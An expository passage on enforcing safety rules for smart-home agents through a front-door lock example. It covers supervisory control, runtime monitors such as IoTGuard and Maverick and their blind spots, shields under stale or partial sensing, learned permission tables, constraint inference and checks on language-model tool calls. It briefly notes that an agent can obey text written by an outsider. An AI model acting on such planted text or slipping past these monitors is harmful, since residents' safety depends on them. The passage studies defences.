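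Let L be the set of all event sequences that can happen in the home, K the sequences that the rule permits (including all their beginnings), and Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events. A supervisor that permits exactly K exists if and only if

KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K

In words, a permitted sequence must remain permitted when any uncontrollable event that could happen next is added to it. The ban on the agent's own unlock commands passes this test because nothing a resident does counts as a command from the agent. "Locked whenever nobody is home" fails it for the same reason that its safe set was empty. Once a resident has unlocked the door, no supervisor can disable the event "the last person leaves".

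When a rule fails the test, the closest rule that a supervisor can enforce is the largest part of K that passes. Raman and colleagues give an example with two robots in a factory. The first picks up items and must deliver each within five steps to a buffer that holds a single item. The second empties the buffer but can break down. If the first robot picks up an item while the buffer is full, a breakdown of the second can make the first miss its deadline, so the closest enforceable rule forbids the first robot from picking anything up until the buffer is empty.

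The closest enforceable rule isn't always useful. Suppose only the agent's motor could turn the lock in the example home, and the door starts locked. Whenever the agent unlocks the door for somebody, that person may leave the house empty and unlocked. The closest enforceable rule is then that the agent never unlocks the door, which keeps burglars out but also prevents residents from leaving.

### What a monitor can enforce

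A household could also leave the agent unchanged and have a separate program watch it. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that observe a program's steps and stop the program just before it breaks a rule. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. They can't enforce a liveness property such as "somebody eventually locks the door", because they have no information about the future.

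A monitor can't enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is the rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Like any rule with a deadline, this is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. If the limit is in program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé et al., 2013) turns this observation into an exact condition by separating the events a monitor can control from those it can only observe. For an ordinary safety property, every violating run has a bad prefix, which is a beginning that no continuation can make acceptable. The paper proves that a rule is enforceable if and only if every violating run has a bad prefix that ends in an event the monitor can block, a program can tell which beginnings are still acceptable,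 and the rule permits the system to start.

One of their examples forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure, but it can block the login. Another requires a delivery within three time units of each request, and this rule is unenforceable because a tick of the clock completes the violation. The rules for the lock divide in the same way:

| Rule | Event that completes a violation | Can a monitor that only blocks commands enforce it? |
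|---|---|---|
| The agent sends no unlock command while nobody is home | The agent's command | Yes |
| No app unlocks the door within a minute of a wrong code on the keypad | The app's command | Yes |
| Locked whenever nobody is home | The last person leaves | No |
| Never unlocked for more than 30 seconds while nobody is home | The clock reaches the limit | No |

Halting the agent wouldn't help with the last two rules, since a halted agent never locks the door. Those rules need something that can send a "lock" command.

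Even the enforceable rules depend on the monitor seeing everything relevant. Schneider assumes that the program can't tamper with its monitor. He also warns that a ban on sending messages works only if somebody has identified every way to send one, including obscure ones. For a front door, the ways to unlock it might include the agent, the maker's phone app, a voice assistant, a keypad and a metal key.

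### IoTGuard: a check before each app acts

*IOTGUARD* (Celik, Tan and McDaniel, 2019) describes a monitor for the apps in a home. One of its rules is "The door must always be locked when the user is not home."

IoTGuard has three parts. The first adds code to an app before the resident installs it. Whenever the app is about to operate a device, the added code sends a server in the home the triggering event, the intended action and any conditions. The second part stores each app's messages as a graph, with arrows from events to the actions they cause. If one app's action is another app's trigger, it joins their graphs. The third part searches the combined graph for forbidden paths, such as one from "user not present" to "door unlocked", and returns "pass" or "reject". The app operates the device only if it receives "pass".

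Combining the graphs matters because apps that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. In one of Celik and colleagues' examples, an app deters burglars by switching the lights on and off so that an empty house looks occupied. A second app uses the living room light to detect that somebody is back, and sets the house to "home" mode. This triggers a third app, which turns on the heater and the slow cooker and unlocks the patio door. The empty house is now unlocked, although none of the three apps contains an obvious mistake.

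Celik and colleagues first tested IoTGuard on 20 apps they had written with deliberate flaws, and it stopped all 12 violations. One app unlocked the front door when a battery ran low, without checking whether anybody was home. They then ran 65 apps from the market, 35 for SmartThings and 30 for IFTTT, in a simulated home with 29 devices. Their summary reports 16 blocked states for this test, but the detailed results list 21, of which 18 arose when apps shared devices. The blocked actions include turning off an alarm and running the heater and the air conditioning together. None of them unlocks a door, so the evidence that IoTGuard protects the lock comes from the apps with deliberate flaws.

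The checks increased the time between an event and the app's response by 17.3%, or about 90 milliseconds, and by 19.8% when five apps interacted. That delay hardly matters for a lock, which often takes more than a second to respond.

IoTGuard, like any monitor that only blocks actions, can do nothing if the last resident leaves the door unlocked and no app responds. Celik and colleagues point out that blocking can also do harm. A resident on vacation may want the door to open for a security service at an agreed time, but the rule about absence would keep the service out.

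### Maverick: a mediator that can also lock the door

Maverick, the system by Mazhar and colleagues whose rules can refer to past events, sits on the network between the devices and everything that sends them commands. All messages pass through it, and it adds no code to the apps. The prototype is a modified message broker (a program that relays messages between devices and software) running on a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer. Maverick keeps its own copy of the home's state, which it builds from the devices' reports.

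A rule in Maverick consists of an invariant and a list of corrective actions. For the front door, the invariant is "If Away Then FrontDoorLocked". If software sends an "unlock" command while the house is empty, Maverick drops the command. When people leave without locking up, the lock reports "unlocked" while the home is in "away" mode, and Maverick sends a "lock" command. Maverick checks the invariants whenever a command is on its way to a device, a device reports a change, or a timer for a multi-step repair expires.

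The part of an invariant after "Then" can refer to the past, using "yesterday" for the previous state and "since" for a longer stretch. The value of "since" follows from the present state and one stored value:

(A since B) now = B now, or [A now and (A since B) one step earlier]

An example invariant is "If the door is unlocked, then the house has not emptied since somebody arrived." The "since" part becomes true when a resident arrives at 17:30. It stays true overnight, becomes false when the last person leaves at 08:11, and remains false until the next arrival. Mazhar and colleagues store only the present and previous values of each part of the formula, so checking an invariant takes no longer after a year than on the first day.

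However, the language can't express durations. Mazhar and colleagues give the example of turning on the cameras once a resident has been away for an hour, and the 30-second rule for the lock can't be expressed either. They left durations out because including them would make their tools for writing and checking rules intractable. Under the simpler invariant, the door locks as soon as the home counts as empty, even if a parent is only strapping a child into the car.

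One of those tools proposes invariants from examples of good and bad days. Given realistic sequences of events, it suggested rules that were too specific, such as requiring the door to be locked a certain number of events before the resident leaves. It found the general rule only when the researchers wrote short sequences with few unrelated events. *Improving the safety of IoT systems using usable policy enforcement* (Mazhar, 2023) also describes an online pilot study of whether people could write such rules themselves. Participants often couldn't, and training made no difference, but most of the 300 responses were unusable because of attempted fraud.

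To test enforcement, Mazhar and colleagues simulated a home with 70 devices and fed it event sequences from a statistical model of home automation. Maverick took 10 corrective actions in 500 ordinary events and 70 in 500 events from a malfunctioning home. These rates are 2% and 14%, although their text gives a range of 10–14%. They inspected the home's state before and after each action and judged all 80 correct. Most concerned attempts to unlock the door after the resident had left. In a smaller test with a real lock, outlet and bulb, Maverick locked the door when the user had left it unlocked.

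With 1,000 invariants, Maverick delayed each message by about 5 milliseconds and cut the number of messages the broker could handle per second by a factor of 42. With 100 invariants, it cut that number by a factor of five. These slowdowns are unlikely to matter in a home with a few dozen devices. More seriously, Maverick doesn't support devices that connect to automation services over encrypted internet connections, because it can't read or stop their messages.

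Mazhar and colleagues criticize IoTGuard for needing the source code of every app, because IFTTT's rules run on IFTTT's own servers, where a resident can't add code. Celik and colleagues tested these rules by rewriting them as SmartThings apps, so their results don't show that IoTGuard would stop the originals. Mazhar and colleagues also note that IoTGuard detects a change in a device only when an app responds to it. If a resident turns the lock and no app reacts, IoTGuard's record of the home is out of date, and it may then block or allow the wrong actions. They report that IoTGuard misses physical effects between devices, as when water from one sets off another. They based this last criticism on their own attempt to rebuild part of the system, since the full program wasn't public.

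The table compares what each approach can do when the house is empty.

| Why the door is unlocked | Mask on the agent | IoTGuard | Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends "unlock" | Blocks it | Blocks it, if the agent's program includes the check | Blocks it |
| Another app on the home's platform sends "unlock" | No effect | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| A rule on IFTTT's servers sends "unlock" | No effect | No effect | Blocks it |
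| A resident leaves without locking up | No effect | No effect | Locks the door afterwards |
| The bolt jams | No effect | No effect | Can only send "lock" again |
| A power cut stops the hub and the broker | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Corrective actions restore the invariant after a violation but don't prevent it, so Maverick meets the looser standard, which allows brief lapses.

### Whether the home can always return to safety

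Mazhar and colleagues proved that no program can determine in advance, for every home, set of rules and unsafe state, whether corrective actions will work.

The proof uses the halting problem. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, following a fixed table of instructions. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever stop. Mazhar and colleagues show how to build an imaginary home that imitates any given machine:

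| Turing machine | Home |
|---|---|
| A cell of the tape | A device |
| The symbol in the cell | The device's setting |
| The machine's internal state | A variable for the home as a whole |
| The position on the tape | A counter |
| One step of the machine | One corrective action |
| The machine stops | The home reaches a safe state |

The home's invariant counts as violated until the Turing machine stops. Each violation triggers a corrective action that changes one device, updates the home's variable and moves the counter, exactly as the machine would change its tape. The home therefore becomes safe if and only if the machine stops. A program that could predict whether any given home becomes safe could also predict whether any given machine stops, which is impossible.

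This imaginary home needs an unlimited number of devices, but the example home has only 24 states, so a program can check them all. Suppose the invariant is that an empty house must be closed and locked, and the corrective action is to send "lock". If the door is closed but unlocked, one command restores the invariant. If the last resident left the door open, the first command extends the bolt but leaves the door open, and a second command changes nothing. Since the state has repeated, the program can report that the corrective action will never work by itself in this case.

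Maverick's own checking tool relies on six assumptions: devices obey commands and report truthfully, communication is reliable, there are finitely many devices, there are finitely many variables, at most one invariant is violated at a time, and only one command or report arrives at a time. Each variable must also have finitely many values, or the number of states would still be infinite. The single-violation assumption keeps the analysis manageable, but the running system can handle several violations at once.

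For a real household, the theorem's assumptions are a bigger concern than the theorem itself. It is safe to assume a finite number of devices, but assuming that devices carry out their commands and that communication is reliable excludes jammed bolts and lost messages, which are the cases where a "lock" command fails. The tool's guarantee is also weak, because it establishes only that some course of events leads back to safety. Even the open door seems to meet that standard, since a resident may come home and shut it.

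### When the occupancy sensor is wrong

Every rule about an empty house depends on correctly detecting whether anyone is home. If a reading is wrong, the mask computed from it is also wrong, even if the designer wrote the rule carefully.

Suppose the residents are away for eight hours and the home system checks the occupancy sensor once a minute. If the sensor wrongly reads "home" in 0.5% of those 480 checks, the ban on unlocking lifts 480 × 0.005 = 2.4 times a day on average. If the errors are independent, at least one occurs on 91% of days, and one is enough to let the agent unlock the door while the residents are out.

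How much harm this does depends on whether another rule requires the agent to lock the door again. An agent whose reward counts only waiting unlocks the door at the first opportunity. If it has only the command rule against unlocking, nothing makes it lock the door again after the false reading, and the empty house stands unlocked for about five of the eight hours on an average day. If the agent must also lock an unlocked house whenever the sensor reads "away", each lapse usually ends at the next check, and the total falls to about 2.4 minutes.

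Requiring several sensors to agree reduces false alarms, but it can make the home overlook people who are there. Suppose each sensor also misses a resident who is at home in 5% of checks, perhaps because the resident is sitting still. With independent errors, the options compare as follows:

| The home counts as occupied when | Times the ban wrongly lifts in eight hours | Chance per check of missing a resident |
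|---|---|---|
| One sensor reads "home" | 2.4 | 5% |
| Both of two sensors read "home" | 0.012 | 9.8% |
| At least two of three sensors read "home" | 0.036 | 0.7% |

When two sensors must agree to lift the ban, they lift it wrongly about once in 83 days, but they miss residents almost twice as often as one sensor does. The home may then lock out a missed resident who is taking out the trash. Requiring any two of three sensors to agree produces fewer errors of both kinds than a single sensor.

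This calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, but a cat can set off two motion sensors in the same hallway. If one in ten false readings has a cause that affects both sensors, the ban lifts about once every four days instead of once every 83. Combining a motion sensor with the location of the residents' phones is better than using two motion sensors, because the two sources are less likely to fail for the same reason.

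### Late and stale readings

A correct sensor reading can also arrive too late. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) presents shields that allow for the longest possible delay. It extends the game between the agent and its surroundings so that the agent has to choose its action before it learns the present state. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) explains how such a shield can replace an unsafe action, for example by preferring states that remain safe under the longest delay. The researchers tested these shields in a driving simulator, where the car had to avoid pedestrians and other cars.

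The motorized front door shows why the longest tolerable delay differs between states. The home takes a reading every ten seconds and has 30 seconds to make an empty house secure. A door that is closed but unlocked needs one command, so the agent can learn of the departure 20 seconds late and still lock it in time. An open door needs three commands, which take the full 30 seconds. If the agent waits for the reading before it acts, a ten-second delay breaks the rule.

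These shields need an upper limit on the delay, but a sensor with a dead battery can stay silent indefinitely. If the battery dies at 08:00 while the residents are at breakfast, the hub may keep "home" as the latest value all day. All 480 checks are then wrong, and the ban on unlocking never applies. A simple remedy is to give every reading an expiry time, after which the system should treat the occupancy as unknown.

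### Acting without knowing the state

If occupancy is unknown, the agent can still choose actions that are safe either way. Carr, Junges and colleagues built shields on this principle in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022). Their shield keeps a list of the states the home could be in, given every action and observation so far. After each step, it works out which states could follow and deletes those that don't fit the new observation. It allows an action only if the agent can still avoid a violation from every list that could result.

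Building the shield requires knowing which changes and observations are possible, but not how likely they are. For rules about avoiding bad states, the model may include changes that never happen. Carr and colleagues found that agents with the shield stayed safe throughout learning. Agents that received the list of possible states without the shield still made unsafe choices, because the list describes the past and present but doesn't rule out actions that lead to bad states.

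In the example home, this method is safe but may be useless. If the occupancy sensor can be wrong in either direction, neither reading rules out an empty house, so "nobody home" always stays on the list and the agent can never unlock the door. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) say more generally, in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, that the method is sound but can be too cautious to use.

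The household can get around this with an observation that is impossible in an empty house. Suppose there is a button on the inside of the door. When somebody presses it, the shield can delete every state with nobody home. If the door is the only way out and its contact sensor never misses an opening, somebody must still be inside until the sensor next reports that the door has opened. The agent may send the unlock command during that time. (Whether somebody then leaves without locking up is a matter for the corrective action.)

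Another difficulty is the number of possible lists, since even 24 states can form more than 16 million. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) describes keeping the computation manageable by building a shield from smaller ones, each of which limits how many states a list can contain.

Scarbro and Mangal use probabilities to make the shield less cautious. They start from a shield that would be correct if the agent knew the true state. Their own shield then allows an action if the probability that the first shield would allow it is at least a threshold β. Suppose that during working hours there is a 10% chance that somebody is home. The sensor reads "home" in 95% of checks when somebody is there and in 0.5% when nobody is. After one "home" reading, the probability that somebody is there is

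0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.005) ≈ 95.5%

With β = 99%, the agent is still not allowed to unlock the door. After a second "home" reading a minute later, the probability exceeds 99.9% if nobody has come or gone and the errors in the two readings are independent.

The 0.5% error rate is an estimate, like the chance of a jammed bolt. Scarbro and Mangal use the same Clopper–Pearson intervals and require the action to meet the threshold for every error rate in them. Five false readings in 1,000 tests give a 95% interval of about 0.16% to 1.16%. At 1.16%, one "home" reading leaves the probability at 90%, while two still raise it above 99%. The shield would wait for the second reading whether it used the 0.5% estimate or the whole interval.

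In tests on four tasks, including steering an aircraft along a runway by camera, the method improved safety compared with earlier shields. The version with a full guarantee was practical only for the smaller models. A faster version based on sampling handled larger models but did not give the same guarantee.

The guarantee holds only if the true error rates lie within the intervals. Scarbro and Mangal point out that conditions in use never exactly match those during data collection. An empty test room, for example, has no cat and no sunlight moving across the floor. To measure the error rate in a particular house, somebody has to keep a record, for some weeks, of when the house was really empty.

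## Learning the permitted actions from household behaviour

Somebody has to write the rules for every mask, shield and monitor described so far, and people often leave out part of what they mean. Software could instead watch the residents for a while and then permit only the actions they took. Jarvis, the home controller whose reward counts waiting and discomfort, works this way. *Jarvis* (Mudgerikar and Bertino, 2020) presents it as a system for any connected home that takes very little human effort to set up, and Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani describe its design in more detail.

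### How Jarvis builds its table

Jarvis models the home as a finite-state machine, like those used for checking rules. Each device has a set of states and actions, and a transition function gives the new state for each combination of state and action. For example, a locked lock that receives "unlock" becomes unlocked. Each combination has exactly one outcome, so the model can't represent a command that sometimes fails, such as when a bolt jams. Each device can perform at most one action per step. Jarvis attributes residents' manual actions to an imaginary app, so it records unlocking a door with a key in the same way as unlocking it from a phone.

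The record consists of episodes, each with a length T and a recording interval I. If T is 60 minutes and I is one minute, Jarvis records the state every minute for an hour and then begins a new episode.

To build the table of permitted transitions, the residents first set up a learning phase, during which they perform or approve actions themselves and are supposed to make sure everything complies with the home's safety policy. For each step, Jarvis stores the current state and the action that followed it as a pair.

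Some of these records will be odd but harmless. A resident may set the heating to 30 °C by mistake, or a lamp may switch itself off. Residents label some of these anomalies, at the time or later, and a small neural network learns from the labels to recognize similar cases. This is meant to prevent Jarvis from classifying them as safety violations.

After this filtering, Jarvis counts how often each transition occurred. Transitions with a count above a threshold all go into the table with the same probability. Every other transition gets probability zero.

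These zeros act as a mask on the agent's actions, but they wouldn't physically stop a door from opening. The agent trains in a simulated home built from the finite-state machine, where it may explore only the transitions in the table. It uses deep Q-learning on random batches of its earlier simulated steps to learn which permitted action is best in each state and at each time.

### The reward

The agent chooses among the permitted actions according to this reward:

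R(S, A, t) = Σ fⱼFⱼ(S, A, t) − (I / kT) Σ ωᵢ(sᵢ, A)(t − t′)

In the first sum, Fⱼ measures one household goal, such as low energy use, low electricity cost or a comfortable temperature, on a common scale, and the residents set its weight fⱼ. The second sum covers inconvenience for the k devices. For each device, ωᵢ is the inconvenience of delaying an action by one unit of time, t is the present time, and t′ is when the residents would normally have wanted the action. Jarvis estimates this part from the residents' past behavior.

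Suppose a home has three devices and hour-long episodes with one-minute intervals, and ω for the lock is 1. Unlocking the door five minutes late then loses 5 / (3 × 60), or about 0.028 points. If energy has a weight of 0.5, an action that improves the energy score by 0.1 gains 0.05 points, so the agent would choose that action even if it caused the delay. A household that dislikes waiting would have to change the balance between the two sums, which Jarvis lets it do with a single ratio.

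The residents' habits therefore determine both which actions the agent may take and when it loses points for not taking them.

### A month of counts

Suppose the residents of the example home complete a 30-day learning phase without a fire. Each day the last person leaves once and the first person comes back once. On 12 of the days, the residents leave the back door, which has its own lock, unlocked for nine hours so that a dog walker can get in. Jarvis records a state and an action every minute. The table shows six of the resulting counts and whether the agent gets permission at each of four thresholds.

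| State | Action | Count | Should the agent be allowed to do this? | Threshold 0 | Threshold 10 | Threshold 28 | Threshold 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away, back door unlocked | do nothing | 6,480 | no | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Home and awake, front door locked | unlock | 48 | yes | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Away, front door locked | unlock | 30 | no | allowed | allowed | allowed | blocked |
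| Away, front door unlocked | lock | 26 | yes | allowed | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| Asleep, front door unlocked | lock | 4 | yes | allowed | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Asleep, front door locked, smoke | unlock | 0 | yes | blocked | blocked | blocked | blocked |

(The residents locked up after leaving on all 30 days, but on four of them they did so before the next reading.)

No threshold gets all six right. The lowest does best, with three, although a cautious designer would probably choose a higher one. Raising the threshold to 28 blocks both of the agent's useful "lock" commands but still lets the agent unlock an empty house.

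The 30 unlockings of an empty house are ordinary homecomings, which are safe because the person unlocking the door is standing in front of it. The recorded pair doesn't include that fact, so the agent gets permission to unlock an empty house at noon. If the residents usually come home at 17:30, the reward also penalises the agent for every minute it leaves the door locked after that, even on an evening when they have gone to the cinema.

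A designer could fix this by adding a variable to the state, such as whether a resident's phone is within a few meters of the door. But the designer would first have to realize that this variable matters, which takes about as much thought as writing the rule.

The back door has such a high count because doing nothing lasts for hours, while locking a door takes one step. A single forgotten day gives "do nothing" a count of 540, so any threshold high enough to exclude it would also exclude every command in the table. If Jarvis counted each occasion once instead, the back door's count would fall from 6,480 to 12, which is still more than the four times somebody locked the front door at night. The residents are supposed to avoid unsafe behaviour during the learning phase, but people who leave a door open for the dog walker presumably think it's safe.

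With more devices, each transition is observed fewer times. If Jarvis compares complete states, unlocking the door with the hall light on is a different transition from unlocking it with the light off. A home with 20 devices that each have two positions has more than a million states. A month of one-minute readings contains 43,200, so the readings can cover at most about 4% of the states, and the agent has no permission to act in the rest.

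### What a quiet month leaves out

Half of the example home's 24 states have smoke in them, and none of these occurs during the month. That leaves 48 of the 96 pairs of state and action with a count of zero, including "do nothing". When something starts burning at 02:10, the agent has no permitted action at all, and the designer must have provided a fallback. (Whether the door should be unlocked while everyone is asleep is also a conflict between two rules, which more data wouldn't settle.)

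Extending the learning phase would hardly help. If smoke occurs once every five years on average, about one month in 60 contains an example. With a threshold of three, the residents would have to unlock the door during at least four fires, which would take about 20 years.

Residents could hold fire drills instead. They can perform or approve actions by hand during the learning phase, so four drills with a simulated smoke reading would be enough to add "unlock" to the table. But this only works for dangers that somebody thinks to rehearse, and that person could have written a rule for them.

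### 214 out of 214

Mudgerikar and Bertino tested Jarvis on 214 hand-made violations collected from earlier research, and it detected all of them. It also distinguished 99.2% of harmless anomalies and malfunctions from real violations.

The 214 cases are dangers that researchers had already described. If they were a random sample of everything that can go wrong in a home, the upper limit of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of missed violations would be 1.7%. Because they aren't, this limit doesn't apply to dangers that nobody had thought of.

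A system that forbids everything unfamiliar can also achieve a perfect detection rate more easily. An empty table, which forbids everything, would detect 214 out of 214 too. The number of safe actions the system blocks is a more demanding test, which the 99.2% figure partly measures. In a home with 20 harmless anomalies a day, the remaining 0.8% would mean a false alarm about every six days. But the figure covers only anomalies that users had produced, so it leaves out safe actions that nobody has ever needed, such as unlocking the door in a fire.

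Later work by the same group shows that a high detection rate on familiar attacks may not carry over to new ones. In *A Security-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Framework for Software Defined Networks*, Mudgerikar, Bertino and colleagues adapted Jarvis to a controller that limits traffic in a computer network. They trained four kinds of classifier on recorded attacks and ordinary traffic, holding out three attacks for testing. A decision tree was 99.9% accurate on familiar attacks but only 53% accurate on new or modified ones. A deep neural network did best on the unfamiliar attacks, with 70% accuracy.

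They then classified whole one-minute episodes, which included unfamiliar attacks and noisy data. The decision tree flagged every malicious episode, but it flagged 99.2% of the harmless ones too. A deep Q-network flagged 94% of the malicious episodes and 42.4% of the harmless ones, which gave it the best overall accuracy, 74%.

The network version learns from examples of attacks, so unfamiliar attacks tend to get through, whereas the home version learns from safe behavior and blocks unfamiliar safe actions. Unlike the home version, the network version also makes security a weighted part of the reward, so the agent can give up some security for faster traffic.

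Mudgerikar and Bertino tested Jarvis's usefulness on datasets from real homes with three goals: minimizing energy use, minimizing energy cost and optimizing temperature. They report significant advantages over the devices' normal behavior. Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani mention the same advantages but give no figures, so it is hard to compare Jarvis with other heating controllers.

The evaluation of Jarvis compared it with unconstrained learning agents only on safety and security. Measuring how much energy or comfort the household gives up for the restrictions would require comparing them on those goals too. Mudgerikar's doctoral dissertation, *Building the Intelligent IOT-EDGE*, examines this trade-off by varying how far the agent may explore safe and unsafe states. It also uses anomaly detection to generate the safety policy while the system is running.

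### Inferring a ban from what people give up

Jarvis makes no distinction among the actions that residents didn't take. But when residents pass up an action that would clearly have benefited them, there is probably a reason, whereas they would leave the heating off in July even without a rule against it.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning uses this difference. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer, from an expert's behaviour, the reward the expert is maximizing. The constrained version takes the reward as known and tries to infer the constraint, as *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) explains.

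*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but in the real world there is a lion on it. The agent trains in a simulator without the lion, so it learns to take the lower bridge. If it also sees an expert take the longer way, it can infer that something is wrong with the lower bridge.

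The method looks for the set of forbidden actions that makes the observed behavior most likely. In the model it uses, the probability of a run τ with return r(τ) is

P(τ) = e^(β r(τ)) / Z if τ contains no forbidden action, and 0 otherwise

Z is the sum of e^(β r) over all permitted runs, where β measures how consistently people choose the runs with the highest reward r. Forbidding an action that people never took makes Z smaller, so the observed runs become more probable.

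Suppose that β = 1 and that on 20 evenings the residents could have unlocked the door from their phones before they got home. This would have avoided the one-point loss for waiting each time, but they never did it. If early unlocking were allowed, the probability of keeping the door locked would be e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁰), or about 0.27, on one evening and about four in a trillion on all 20. If it were forbidden, the probability would be 1, so a ban explains their behaviour far better.

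If heating the house on a July day loses three points compared with leaving the heating off, residents with no ban would still leave it off with a probability of 0.95 on one day and 0.38 on all of 20 days. A ban raises the 20-day probability only from 0.38 to 1, so 20 days without heating are poor evidence that a rule exists.

An earlier method by Scobee and Sastry adds forbidden state-action pairs one at a time, always choosing the pair that most raises the probability of the expert's demonstrations. This requires a finite list of pairs and a known model of the environment. Anwar and colleagues instead use a neural network to estimate whether each action is permitted. They train an agent under the current estimate, compare its behavior with the expert's, and make the network less permissive of actions that the agent takes but the expert avoids. An extra term in the objective favors the smallest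 set of constraints that explains the data. In their simulations, the learned constraints also worked for agents with different bodies or rewards.

Their constraints depend only on the current state and action, so a 30-second limit on how long a door stays unlocked would need a timer in the state. Jarvis has a similar limitation. Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani suggest adding more information about time to the state, though this would increase the number of states and the computation required.

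The approach should in principle handle smoke better than counting does. Smoke arises by chance, so its absence from the demonstrations doesn't show that anybody was avoiding it. A method that accounts for chance and adds few constraints should therefore not forbid unlocking the door in a fire. Any requirement to unlock it would have to come from the reward or another rule.

A more serious problem in homes is that the method assumes people obey all the constraints and otherwise maximize a known reward. If residents keep the living room at 22 °C because they like it warm, but the reward counts only energy use, the method may wrongly conclude that cooler rooms are forbidden.

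In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) try to separate such preferences from rules that apply to everybody. They used a 6 × 6 grid with two kinds of traveler. One preferred grass and the other preferred rocks, but neither could enter water. Their program received ten routes from each kind, mixed together without labels. It cycled through sorting the routes into groups, estimating what each group liked, and marking squares as forbidden if this made all the routes more probable.

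The program correctly marked the water but also marked several ordinary squares that neither traveler had visited. These squares correspond to the smoke states of the example home, so a method based on likelihood can still make the same mistake as counting. The program can also make the opposite mistake. It considers only unvisited squares as candidates, so it could never forbid something that even one person had done, such as leaving the back door unlocked.

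### Learning without unsafe examples

Training an agent to see where its behavior differs from the expert's can involve letting it break the rule. Offline methods avoid this by using only recorded data, but Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, point out that the main earlier offline method still needs recordings of behavior that may have been unsafe. For a front door, that could mean recordings of a house left empty and unlocked.

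Their own method needs only safe demonstrations. It first uses them to learn a model of how the system responds to actions, at least in situations close to those in the data. It then uses the model to simulate slightly different behavior that would have earned more reward. Since the experts didn't behave that way, the method treats the simulated behavior as evidence of a constraint. In the example home, it would simulate unlocking the door at 17:25, so nobody would have to try it.

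The method also uses the mathematics of constrained optimization. If an expert stops where going a little further would have earned more reward, the constraint probably lies there. In simulated robot tasks, the method used less data than earlier offline methods, recovered constraints more accurately, and led to safer behavior.

It assumes, however, that the demonstrations are locally optimal and that rewards and constraints change smoothly with the state and action. These assumptions suit a thermostat better than a lock, because one can ask what another half a degree would have gained, whereas a lock has only two positions. The experiments also didn't include a home.

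An agent can also learn the behavior directly, without an explicit rule. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, train policies to follow the constraints shown in expert demonstrations, and report that this works with several types of constraint at once. The drawback is that a household with only a learned policy has no list of permitted actions to read and correct.

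### Labeled examples and rules from another home

Residents could also label examples as good or bad. A single labeled example can rule out a whole set of possible rules, even when the event is too rare to carry much weight in a count. *Maverick*'s rule synthesizer uses good and bad histories in this way. *Learning Personalized and Context-Aware Violation Detection Rules* applies labeled data to a different danger, that visitors or outsiders will trigger a home's automations, for instance with a voice command.

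Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani suggest shortening Jarvis's learning phase with symbolic learning, in particular a program called FastLAS. FastLAS searches for logical rules that explain a set of positive and negative examples, given some background knowledge. For a home, this would include which devices can let somebody in from outside. If several rules fit the examples, FastLAS selects the shorter ones, because they are usually more general. It would select "locked when nobody is home" over "locked when nobody is home, it is a weekday and the hall light is off", even if every example came from a weekday with the light off.

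A preference for shorter rules can remove a necessary exception. "Locked when everyone is asleep" is shorter than "locked when everyone is asleep, unless there is smoke", and examples from a month without smoke fit both. One handwritten negative example, with smoke, sleeping residents and a locked door, would exclude the shorter rule.

General rules learned in one home could then be reused in other homes. Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani propose a program that would select the rules relevant to the devices in the new home. During a short training phase, it would compare these rules with what the residents there do. It would keep the rules that their actions confirm, discard the others, and create new rules for actions that none of the old ones cover. Households could share rules through an online community.

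They propose this for future research and report no test of it. They also suggest transferring an agent's learned Q-values to a new system to speed up training, which they say also needs evaluation. The closest tested result is probably from Anwar and colleagues, whose constraints carried over to new simulated agents, but changing the robot's body is a different kind of change from moving to another house with different people.

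The confirmation phase would probably also discard rules for emergencies. Two weeks is long enough to confirm that the new residents lock the door at night, but there probably won't be a fire in that time. A rule about unlocking the door when there is smoke would then remain unconfirmed, so the program would discard it. It could avoid this by discarding only rules that the residents' behavior contradicts, and asking the residents about rules it had no chance to test.

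## Rules for language-model agents and household robots

A language model that runs a home is trained before it is installed, so the household can't mask commands during training. When a resident says "I'm nearly home, get the place ready", the model writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a function and its arguments, such as "unlock, front door", and other software carries it out. There is also no list of four actions to mask, because a call can name any device and any setting. The rule therefore has to apply to the proposed call, after the model writes it and before the device receives it.

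This agent loses no points when a resident waits at the door, but it can still send "unlock" to an empty house if it misunderstands a request or obeys text that an outsider wrote. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) describes HomeBench, a set of 175,000 smart-home test cases. In the hardest category, which mixes valid and invalid instructions for several devices, the best model in the original tests succeeded 38% of the time.

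### The lock rule as a check on tool calls

*AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a language for such checks and applied it to programs that write code, household robots and self-driving cars. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement. For example, a payment can trigger a rule, which then requires the user's confirmation if the amount is above a limit. The lock rule fits the same form:

| Part | Front door |
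|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent proposes a call that unlocks the front door |
| Condition | Nobody is home, or the latest occupancy reading is over two minutes old |
| Enforcement | Hold the call until a resident confirms it |

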